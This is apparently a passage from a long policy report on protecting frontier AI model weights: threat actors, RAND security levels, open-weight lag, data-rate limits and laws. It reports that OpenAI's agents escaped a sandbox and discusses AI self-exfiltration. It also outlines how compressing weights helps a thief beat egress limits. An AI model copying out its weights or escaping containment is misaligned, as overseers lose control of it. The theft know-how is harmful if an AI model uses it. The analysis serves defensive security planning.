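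Allies also spy on the United States. Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, went to prison in 1987 for passing secrets to Israel. Allies might have more reason to steal weights if the best models stopped being available abroad. A government without access to a restricted model such as Mythos Preview might want its own copy, if only to test its own networks. Nobody has publicly accused an ally of trying this. An ally might do little harm with a stolen model, but its security could be worse than the developer's, so the weights might then reach someone more dangerous.

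These states would gain something different from what China would. China has a large AI industry and might use stolen weights to catch up. North Korea has no frontier developers and would mainly use a stolen model as a tool. The danger Amodei put first in Anthropic's July statement was governments building models more powerful than American ones, and few apart from China's could hope to do that. The smaller states are therefore more a reason to worry about models spreading than about losing a race.

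### The comparison with nuclear material

Governments have guarded plutonium and highly enriched uranium for decades for much the same reasons. They don't wait to learn who might steal the material, because almost any thief would be dangerous, and most of the people a bomb would kill have no say in how well the owner protects the material. Plutonium and frontier weights are also both hard to make but much easier to use once someone has them, so it makes sense to put the strongest protection where they are made and stored.

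Unlike plutonium, model weights can be copied. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that it can't rule out a bomb. A thief who takes that much has only those 8 kilograms, and an inspector can discover the loss by measuring what is left. A thief who copies weights can make a thousand more copies within a week, and the original stays in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

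Governments can also recover nuclear material. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Tennessee from Kazakhstan, where it had been poorly guarded since the Soviet collapse. Seizing a hard drive of stolen weights doesn't ensure that they have been recovered, because copies may remain elsewhere. Weights also give off no radiation that a detector at a border could pick up.

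The differences make prevention more important for weights than for plutonium, because the later safeguards are missing, but also less likely to work forever. Plutonium stays scarce because making it takes a reactor, and stealing enough for one bomb doesn't make it any cheaper to produce enough for another. The abilities of a frontier model get easier to reproduce every month, even if nobody steals anything. Governments can therefore aim to keep plutonium from terrorists permanently, but guarding weights may only delay them.

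AI chips resemble plutonium more than model weights do. Chips are scarce physical objects that few factories can make, nobody can copy, and inspectors can count. Weights are more like a bomb design. Spies have stolen bomb designs before, and a design is of limited use without fissile material.

### Checking an agreement on AI

Countries that wanted to limit dangerous AI would need to check on one another. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain how they might do this, using the United States and China as the main example. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips, by counting them in data centres or by using chips built to report their location. They would then check what the chips were doing, for example by rerunning a sample of a data centre's work and comparing the results with its records.

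Weight security matters when an agreement limits how countries use a model. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to run their strongest hacking models only with filters and monitoring. Inspectors could verify this in a data centre they knew about, but not on computers unknown to them. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre and watching it closely.

A stolen copy would also give a cheating government an excuse. If an attack showed signs of having used an American model, Washington could blame whoever had stolen the weights, and Beijing would have no good way to tell whether that was true.

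Inspectors could verify a limit on training without knowing where existing weights were, by tracking chips to check that nobody was training a very large new model. Theft could still undermine the limit, because improving stolen weights takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. Scher and Thiergart accept that the size of a training run is only sometimes a guide to a model's danger, and that agreements may later have to cover how countries use or retrain models. Keeping weights from spreading therefore seems necessary for limits on use, but not for every limit on AI.

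China would benefit from such an arrangement too. It could check that American companies were complying, and a leaked American model would be as useful for attacking a hospital in Shanghai as one in Chicago. Amodei similarly thinks that testing models before release would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on preventing AI-made biological weapons because it is in China's interest.

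Chinese officials would have reasons to be sceptical, though. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need an agreement if it kept its lead through strict chip controls and very strong security around weights. The same security could therefore help either to verify a treaty or to make one unnecessary. Beijing would have more reason to see it as a means of verification if Washington offered to let Chinese inspectors carry out some checks.

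Inspection also conflicts with secrecy. A foreign inspector inside a data centre could be a spy, and giving the inspector access to the model could lead to the theft the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart propose, among other measures, hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals only the result. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a capable state, and that most of the methods need years of research. They list protecting weights among the work countries should start early.

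Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, which is currently the biggest obstacle to an agreement to keep weights in known places. Such an agreement would require them to stop publishing the weights of their most dangerous models.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight models limit what a developer gains by securing a closed one. If anyone can download an equally capable model four months after the closed model's release, preventing a theft delays the spread of those capabilities by at most four months from that release.

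Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best available models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best available model was not clearly better. Under a stricter comparison, which required the open model to score higher than the closed one, the lag was six months. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 had been three months, so the gap had not been closing on this measure.

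The lag could be longer than these figures show. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Some of that difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. Epoch also can't measure models that developers haven't released.

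AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of open-weight models in hacking at 4 to 7 months, based on two Chinese models. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as a model five months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not the best at hacking when it came out, so its lag on that test was more than seven months. The long attacks are weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were fewer of them.

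Open models can also be much cheaper to run, which gives criminals another reason to prefer them. At list prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### What the head start is worth

Suppose that a developer releases a closed model today and an equally capable open-weight model arrives in month 4. If good security prevents a theft in month 1, it buys

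4 − 1 = 3 months.

After that, anyone can download the open model, so the stolen copy no longer matters much. The table shows how the gain changes with the length of the lag and the date of the theft.

| Equal open model arrives | Theft two months before release | Theft in month 1 | Theft in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Month 7 | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
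| Never | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The benefit of preventing a theft is sensitive to the lag. If the true lag were eight months instead of four, preventing a theft in month 1 would delay the spread of the weights by seven months instead of three. Security also matters more before release than after it, because a thief who copies a finished model early can use it before the public knows it exists.

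The three months also recur with each new model. A thief who could copy every frontier model as it came out would always have a frontier model, while criminals who relied on open models would stay about four months behind.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use that time if they have the closed model and attackers don't. A software company could use the model to look for flaws in its products and write fixes, then send them to customers. A hospital could install the fixes and disconnect equipment too old to repair.

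Three months is a short time for this work. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue in March 2017, about two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya, and both attacks still infected many computers that lacked it. Fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A company that spent the three months writing fixes but delivered them slowly could end up worse off.

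A delay of a few months would do even less to prepare anyone for a biological attack, because Amodei expects defending against a weaponised virus to take several years even in the best case.

The gain is much larger if no open model ever catches up. This could happen if developers decided that a certain ability was too dangerous to publish, if governments forbade publication, or if the companies that publish weights ran short of chips. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its estimate of the lag can't predict whether open models will make the same jumps. Kimi K3 had not done so when AISI tested it with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind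 the leading American models at hacking. Securing the weights probably delays the spread of abilities like these by more than the estimated four months.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether developers should keep publishing weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the dispute to the success of Kimi K3 and reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. On July 24, a group of companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. The letter had 77 signatories in its first few days, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250.

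The signatories argue that open models let hospitals, factories and start-ups use AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think closed models are not necessarily safer, since they can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see. They also argue that if only a few companies held the best models, each would be a single point of failure. They say open models would let many more people find flaws, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

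Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort and that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He also thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not make anyone safer, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." But he disputed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely.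 He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to determine which are too dangerous to release.

The attack on Hugging Face gave the letter's supporters a good example. CBS News reports that safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged the company's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

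Hugging Face's experience is a good argument for letting defenders use models without heavy filters, but a weaker one for publishing frontier weights, because GLM-5.2, the model the company used, helped even though it was some months behind the frontier. Developers could also give trusted defenders an unfiltered version of a closed model, although somebody would have to decide whom to trust, and a small company under attack might not have time to apply.

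One difficulty with Amodei's proposal is that tests of open models are often limited. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed standards for testing, and most met none. This doesn't prove that the models were dangerous, but many developers published weights without first running tests suited to the risk of a release they could never withdraw.

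### Guarding some weights and publishing others

The proliferation argument is hard to reconcile with support for open-weight models. If the danger is that more people will hold the weights, publishing them is worse than almost any theft, because a thief may keep a copy secret for years, while publication makes one available to everyone immediately. Anyone who thinks the spread of a model is dangerous enough to justify expensive security should be at least as worried about its release.

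*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists weight security and limits on open release together as ways to stop powerful models from spreading. It also lists making models run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked copy would be hard to use.

Google and OpenAI signed the July letter but keep their best models closed. A company can do both without contradicting itself if it has reasons for security besides proliferation, such as protecting its investment. It can also publish models that would do little harm and guard the rest. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends a system like this, in which a developer has to show that a model is safe before opening it further. The paper also points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The careful company's security then still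 protects its property but does less to keep the capability from spreading.

A developer can filter a model's training data, run tests and warn users before publishing it, while a thief may take a version that has had none of this preparation. A supporter of open release might therefore argue that publication and theft are different. This is fair when developers do the preparation, but Paskov and colleagues found that few developers had done all the testing the researchers recommend. Safeguards added after training don't last long either. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means someone has removed a model's tendency to refuse. Licences are not much help, since Meta's models were allegedly used in Chinese military work that their licence forbade.

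Nevo and colleagues at RAND avoid the conflict by leaving published models out of their study, since guarding particular copies of them has no value. They think the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. The EU's Code of Practice likewise calls for protection against unauthorised copying only until the developer publishes the model or securely deletes it. A hospital that runs an open model still has to stop intruders from tampering with it, but has reason to prevent copying only if it has retrained the model on private data.

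The value of securing model weights depends partly on the developer's plans. If a company intends to publish a model's weights six months after finishing it, security can delay their spread by at most six months. Security could matter for years if the company has decided never to publish the weights because the model is too dangerous, provided that no other developer publishes a similar model.

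## Whether these arguments call for different protections

If a defence that keeps out the Chinese state also keeps out everyone else, a developer needs only one security plan, and its reason for adopting that plan hardly matters. RAND's lists of measures for each security level offer the best public test of this claim. They mostly support it for attacks by outside hackers, but less so for insiders and for AI systems that copy themselves to outside computers. Some related policies, such as vetting staff by nationality, make sense under only one or two of the arguments.

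### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

RAND's SL3 is meant to protect against gangs and insiders, SL4 against ordinary state operations, and SL5 against top-priority state operations. The table compares some of the main measures.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |
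| Staff access | Software that makes copying difficult; several people approve sensitive actions | Specialised hardware for every outside connection; a built-in delay for review | Supervision for everyone; routine inspection of devices |
| Personnel | Insider-threat programme | Advanced insider-threat programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
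| While the model runs | Limits on how many queries one login can make | Confidential computing, when available | Constant response times, so that timing gives nothing away |
| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, so a developer at SL5 also has an insider-threat programme. Independent layers are defences that don't fail together, so a thief has to defeat every one. RAND asks for more layers at the higher levels because states may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

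The main aim at SL3 is to leave attackers as few ways in as possible. Staff run the model through narrow software that doesn't let them copy the weights. The company also watches for unusual activity, sets traps for intruders, and hires outside experts to attack its systems, sometimes in the role of an insider. RAND also recommends that the company check every supplier, including its air conditioning supplier.

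At SL4 the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most important points. It may have to redesign its data centres so that physical devices enforce the rules. It also vets its investors. RAND expects SL4 to reduce convenience and productivity more than SL3 does. SL5 adds rules on moving data that would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts out of the room. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that it would probably require government help.

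The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the lower security levels but not about the top two. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either extreme is right, going beyond SL3 gives a developer little extra protection against the most capable states, and the China argument calls for roughly the same protections as the others.

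### What to build first

RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights and judged only eight of them feasible for states but probably beyond gangs and insiders. A company worried only about China would therefore start with much the same security work as one worried only about criminals.

They would differ over when to stop adding protections. Blocking only eight more attacks could require data centres like the ones Nevo proposes, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

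Companies could reach SL3 much sooner. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attacks. RAND adapted the controls from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and designed them so that a company could implement them within six to 12 months. A company that started at publication would finish by about August 2027.

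The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has only 43 controls but is meant to provide protection against leading states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staffing, which companies have to plan years ahead, so the number of controls is a poor guide to how much work they require.

RAND generally recommends getting one level working before investing in the next, but says a company that needs several levels within a few years should start early on the parts that take longest. So even a policymaker who cares only about China has good reason to demand SL3 first. The arguments about gangs and insiders matter most in the years before SL5 is ready, because they give a company a reason to finish SL3 even if it doubts that it will ever keep out a determined state.

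Some of those arguments also support protections above SL3, however. Russia and North Korea could also mount operations that require SL4 or higher to stop. And if AI tools give criminal gangs abilities that RAND expected only of states, a company will need some of the higher-level measures to stop them.

### Insiders and AI systems

The measures against insiders and outside gangs only partly overlap, so SL3 combines both sets.

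Frequent software updates stop a gang from exploiting old flaws but don't stop an engineer with a valid login. Requiring a second person's approval works against both that engineer and a hacker with a stolen login. A programme for reporting colleagues' worrying behaviour mainly defends against insiders. RAND warns that extra spending on one kind of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another.

The dominance argument holds for RAND's levels partly because RAND put the insider measures into SL3 and made the levels cumulative. A company that designed its own defences around Chinese hackers might leave those measures out. It would have less reason to do so if it took seriously the risk of China recruiting its staff. A spy and an idealist with the same permissions can copy the same file, so many of the controls that stop one would stop the other, as long as the company applied them to everyone.

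AI systems fit the argument less well. Defences against states would also obstruct a model trying to copy itself, because it would have to move the weights through the same network. But the first version of the SL5 standard contains no measures specific to AI systems that turn against their developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests some measures of this kind, such as restricting and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, reviewing code to limit their opportunities for sabotage, and collecting evidence about whether they are inclined to deceive people.

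A company worried only about foreign hackers would have no reason to test its own model's honesty. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents started with a login that the company had given them, so stronger defenses against outsiders would not have stopped their first steps. Self-exfiltration is therefore the argument that most clearly calls for additional protections, although many of the controls it shares with the other arguments are just as necessary.

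### A limit on how fast data can leave

Limiting outgoing data is one of the measures that can work against several kinds of thief. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second the transfer takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

At 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, it takes about 9.3 days, so the developer has more than a week to notice.

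Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress a model before stealing it, and can compress it much more than a company that has to keep the compressed version running well. The thief has to restore the model only once and can spend time and computing power on doing so.

The method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest match from a limited set of patterns. It then does the same with the remaining errors. After the theft, the thief rebuilds an approximate copy of the weights and briefly retrains the model to recover its abilities.

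Brown and colleagues report compressing a small open-weight model, Qwen2-1.5B, 16-fold while losing 1.6 percent in accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. The retraining used only about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training. They think 100-fold compression is possible and that larger models may be easier to compress. But they did not test a frontier model, and their evidence about larger models comes mostly from how closely the compressed weights match the originals, which is weaker than a test of what the restored models can do.

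| Size of the file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, uncompressed | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 16 times smaller | 8.3 minutes | 13.9 hours |
| 100 times smaller | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |

Brown and colleagues estimate a thief's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance that the developer detects the theft on any given day and T is the number of days it takes. Suppose that p is 20 percent. At 10 megabits per second, the chance of copying the uncompressed file without detection is

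0.8^9.3 ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent.

With 16-fold compression, T falls to about 0.58 days and the chance rises to 88 percent. The 20 percent is invented, but the comparison shows that a developer should set its limit according to how small a thief could make the file. To bring T back to nine days, the developer would have to lower the limit to about 0.6 megabits per second.

A limit that low might interfere with a popular service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful protection that needn't hinder legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

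The limit works the same way whether the weights are going to Beijing or to a gang in Europe. It is less useful against anyone who can get into the building, because Brown and colleagues assume that the thief can't plug in a drive, and an employee or a spy might be able to. An administrator, or an AI agent with administrator rights, might also raise a limit that exists only in software. SL4 deals with both problems by banning devices near the weights and building the limit into hardware.

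### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic based its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard mainly on the danger of theft by non-state actors. It introduced the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that it did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required protection against theft by non-state attackers for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage. The policy reserved protection against states for a higher standard, ASL-4, which would apply to models that could substantially help a state weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI development.

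The ASL-3 standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and some insiders. It also covers broad state campaigns that don't single out Anthropic. It excludes states that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups that Anthropic thought had state-level resources or backing and could develop new kinds of attack.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls the company added. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires automatically. Company computers block software that Anthropic hasn't approved. About 5 percent of employees worked on security or closely related tasks.

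Anthropic also started limiting outgoing data, with limits it called preliminary. To set them, it had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which made suspicious transfers easier to detect. It hoped to eventually make the limits low enough that even an intruder deep inside its network would struggle to steal the weights unnoticed. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that achieving this will be harder than one would expect from the size of the original file.

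### The exclusion of sophisticated insiders

Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect the same month, reduced the number of insiders that the standard covers. Anthropic had previously excluded explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, with or without any connection to a state, and defined them as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision to a footnote.

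The definition depends on access, so it leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights. Those employees still have to follow the two-person rule, and Anthropic had also planned exercises simulating an insider attack and a programme to encourage reporting of insider risks. The exclusion means only that Anthropic did not claim its defences could stop these people.

Anthropic gives two reasons. The weapons scenarios behind the standard involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought those people were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also thought too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk significantly.

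The first reason seems weak if a thief might publish the weights. One employee could then give an unguarded model to as many people as a jailbreak could, and Anthropic could not undo the leak, whereas it might be able to fix a jailbreak. The second reason is more persuasive as a claim about likelihood, but even a small chance of an irreversible leak may justify considerable precautions. RAND's SL3, by comparison, covers insiders, including those with the most access.

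### What Anthropic and its competitors promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that reach CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections.

For models that reach CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. But in its own plan for such models, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of misuse.

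The strictest recommendations apply to models that could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. For these, Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4, along with controls that would prevent catastrophic harm by malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. These controls are much broader than the ASL-3 standard and apply regardless of nationality. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and complete logs of critical AI development, which it would use AI to search for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders.

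Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the industry recommendations, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of development. This is the competition problem Nevo described. As a result, Anthropic has promised much less security than it thinks the most capable models need.

The policy also makes SL4 depend on who the likely attackers are. Anthropic would match its security to the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible system of industry-wide safety rules. Developers and states within such a system would no longer have to treat one another as threats to their weights. A reliable agreement with China could therefore reduce the security a company needs, although gangs and terrorists would remain outside the agreement.

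Competitors' frameworks from 2025 also tied security to what a model could do, but they defined the required security differently. Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for weapons risks and higher RAND levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. xAI aimed to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. OpenAI listed kinds of security control for its more dangerous models but did not adopt RAND's levels. These documents may not reflect the companies' commitments in late 2026, since such policies can change quickly. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July of that year. The documents also don't show how well the companies carry out their commitments.

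### Keeping algorithmic insights secret

The China argument differs most from the others over algorithmic insights, the know-how for building a model. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years contain three such periods, so a developer using two-year-old methods would need

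2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times

as much computing to get the same result. This overstates what a thief would gain today if most of the relevant methods are already public. But a country short of chips would benefit greatly from methods that need fewer of them.

Only a thief able to train models can use these insights. The commercial argument therefore supports keeping them secret too, while the arguments about gangs and terrorists give little reason to do so.

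Keeping insights secret also burdens staff more than guarding weights does. Researchers know the ideas and can give them away at a conference or in casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways insights can leak, and conclude that the most important defence is dividing information so that few people know all of it. At their two highest security levels, a company might need government-standard vetting, rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

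A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. That would be a sensible compromise for a company worried mainly about gangs, terrorists and self-exfiltration. A company convinced that China could use its insights to overtake it would have reason to accept many more restrictions on its researchers.

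### Vetting by nationality

None of the measures in RAND's summaries of its five security levels mentions nationality. But SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets, and if the government extended its clearance rules to the staff, most non-citizens would lose access. Senators Banks and Grassley's question about Chinese nationals came closer to a nationality test.

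A simple calculation shows when such a test would be useful. Suppose that 40 employees can reach the weights and 16 of them are Chinese nationals. Suppose also that each Chinese national has a 0.3 percent chance per year of trying to steal the weights, three times the figure for everyone else. The expected number of attempts per year is

16 × 0.003 + 24 × 0.001 = 0.072,

or about one every 14 years. Excluding all 16 reduces the number to 0.024, or one every 42 years. Reducing access to ten people with the same mix of nationalities brings it down to 0.018, or one every 56 years.

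These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones. In this example, excluding Chinese nationals would work better than reducing the group to ten only if they were more than four and a half times as likely as their colleagues to attempt a theft. That is possible, since Beijing can threaten relatives in China and has more reason to recruit people with ties there. But the exclusion would not reduce the risk from the other 24 employees, and a company that announced it might lose talented researchers who never needed access to the weights.

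Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better software for working with the weights makes it easier to limit access, because researchers can do more without handling the weights directly.

### Where the requirements differ

The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each argument supports six requirements.

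| Requirement | China | Criminals and rivals | Insider leaks | Self-exfiltration | Terrorism | Proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting by nationality | Some | Little | Little | None | Little | Little |
| Insider controls for every nationality | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Strong |
| Secrecy of algorithmic insights | Strong | Strong for rivals, little for gangs | Some | Little | Little | Some |
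| Limits on open release | Mixed | Some | None | None | Strong for the most dangerous models | Strong |
| Safeguards on accounts | Strong | Strong | None | Little | Strong | Some |
| Withholding weights from allies | Little | Some | Some | Little | Some | Strong |

Insider controls that ignore nationality have the broadest support. Even someone who accepts only the China argument should want them, because China can bribe or blackmail an American. RAND also thinks a company could put them in place within a year.

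The China argument can be used both for and against open release. If China would gain a military advantage by stealing a frontier model, an American company shouldn't give China that model by publishing its weights. But if American companies publish nothing, businesses around the world may come to depend on Chinese open-weight models. The terrorism and proliferation arguments don't involve this second concern, so they more consistently support limits on releasing the most dangerous models.

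Account safeguards are meant to prevent distillation and misuse rather than the theft of a weight file, so they would not help a company worried only about leaks by its own staff.

The arguments also lead to different advice about sharing weights with allies. Giving the British government a copy does little harm if the aim is to stay ahead of China, and it may strengthen the alliance. But it is a drawback if the aim is to limit the number of holders, since even a friendly government adds one. RAND also observes that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. The reliability of an ally's promise to protect a copy therefore depends on its future governments.

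A developer could give an ally an account instead of a copy of the model, but a foreign intelligence service might not want an American company to see its questions. Confidential computing might eventually let the ally run the model in its own data centre without being able to read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded confidential computing as an important next step for weight security.

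## Whether these arguments persuade policymakers

Politicians rarely explain fully why they voted for a law, so there is mostly indirect evidence of which arguments for securing weights persuade them. Recent laws in Europe and the United States justify weight security without mentioning China. In Congress, however, China is probably still the argument most likely to win bipartisan support.

### What would count as evidence

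The reasons written into a law are ones its sponsors were willing to defend in public, but they may not be the ones that persuaded the sponsors, who also choose reasons that will win votes. Testimony at hearings is also limited as evidence of what persuades policymakers. When Anthropic's head of national security told senators that American leadership might depend on AI, he showed which argument his company expected to work, but not whether it persuaded them.

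Budgets are better evidence, since money spent on one threat isn't available for another. But agencies sometimes describe projects they already wanted in whatever terms are popular that year.

Votes show how many members support a bill but not why. Suppose that a chamber has 100 members. Forty would vote for a weight-security bill if its sponsors gave either China or terrorism as the reason, 15 only if they mentioned China, and 10 only if they mentioned terrorism. The other 35 would always vote no. A bill that gives both reasons gets

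40 + 15 + 10 = 65 votes.

The bill would pass with 55 votes on the China argument alone, but the terrorism argument alone would get it only 50, one short of a majority. If China added 10 votes and terrorism 15, instead of the reverse, the bill would still get 65 votes with both arguments, but it would need the terrorism argument to pass. Nobody could tell from the final vote which argument the bill depended on.

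We can learn even less from votes on very large bills. The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) authorises about $900 billion of spending, so a vote for it is almost no evidence of what a member thinks of any one section.

### What the laws and plans say

The European Union has the most detailed text. Its AI Act obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect them, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each company that signs the code to define a "security goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors." The last group presumably includes foreign states.

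The Code also counts AI systems as possible insiders. Companies have to guard against models that commit sabotage or copy out their own weights. The main measure it lists against self-exfiltration is a sandbox, but OpenAI's agents got out of one in July 2026, so a sandbox alone may not be enough. The Code also lists a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encryption, background checks on staff who might get access, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. A company can use different measures if they achieve the same objectives, and it doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model.

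California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, asks for much less. The legislature's reasons were "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control," according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties." In an analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly called the bill "light-touch" and said that it did not prescribe any particular standards.

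A company must still follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. But a company could limit its obligations by promising little in the framework. The law also counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a company that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would not have to report it on that ground, even though a warning might help most at that point.

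New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in March 2026, the act uses almost the same words about unreleased weights as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The two states passed these rules by very different margins. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29 to 8 in the California Senate and classes the bill as partisan because both its sponsors were Democrats. The New York Senate passed the RAISE amendments 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, so many Republicans voted for them. That vote does not show that arguments about hacking and biological attacks persuaded both parties. New York already had a RAISE Act, and the amendments made it apply to fewer developers, so a senator who disliked the original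 could have voted for them for that reason.

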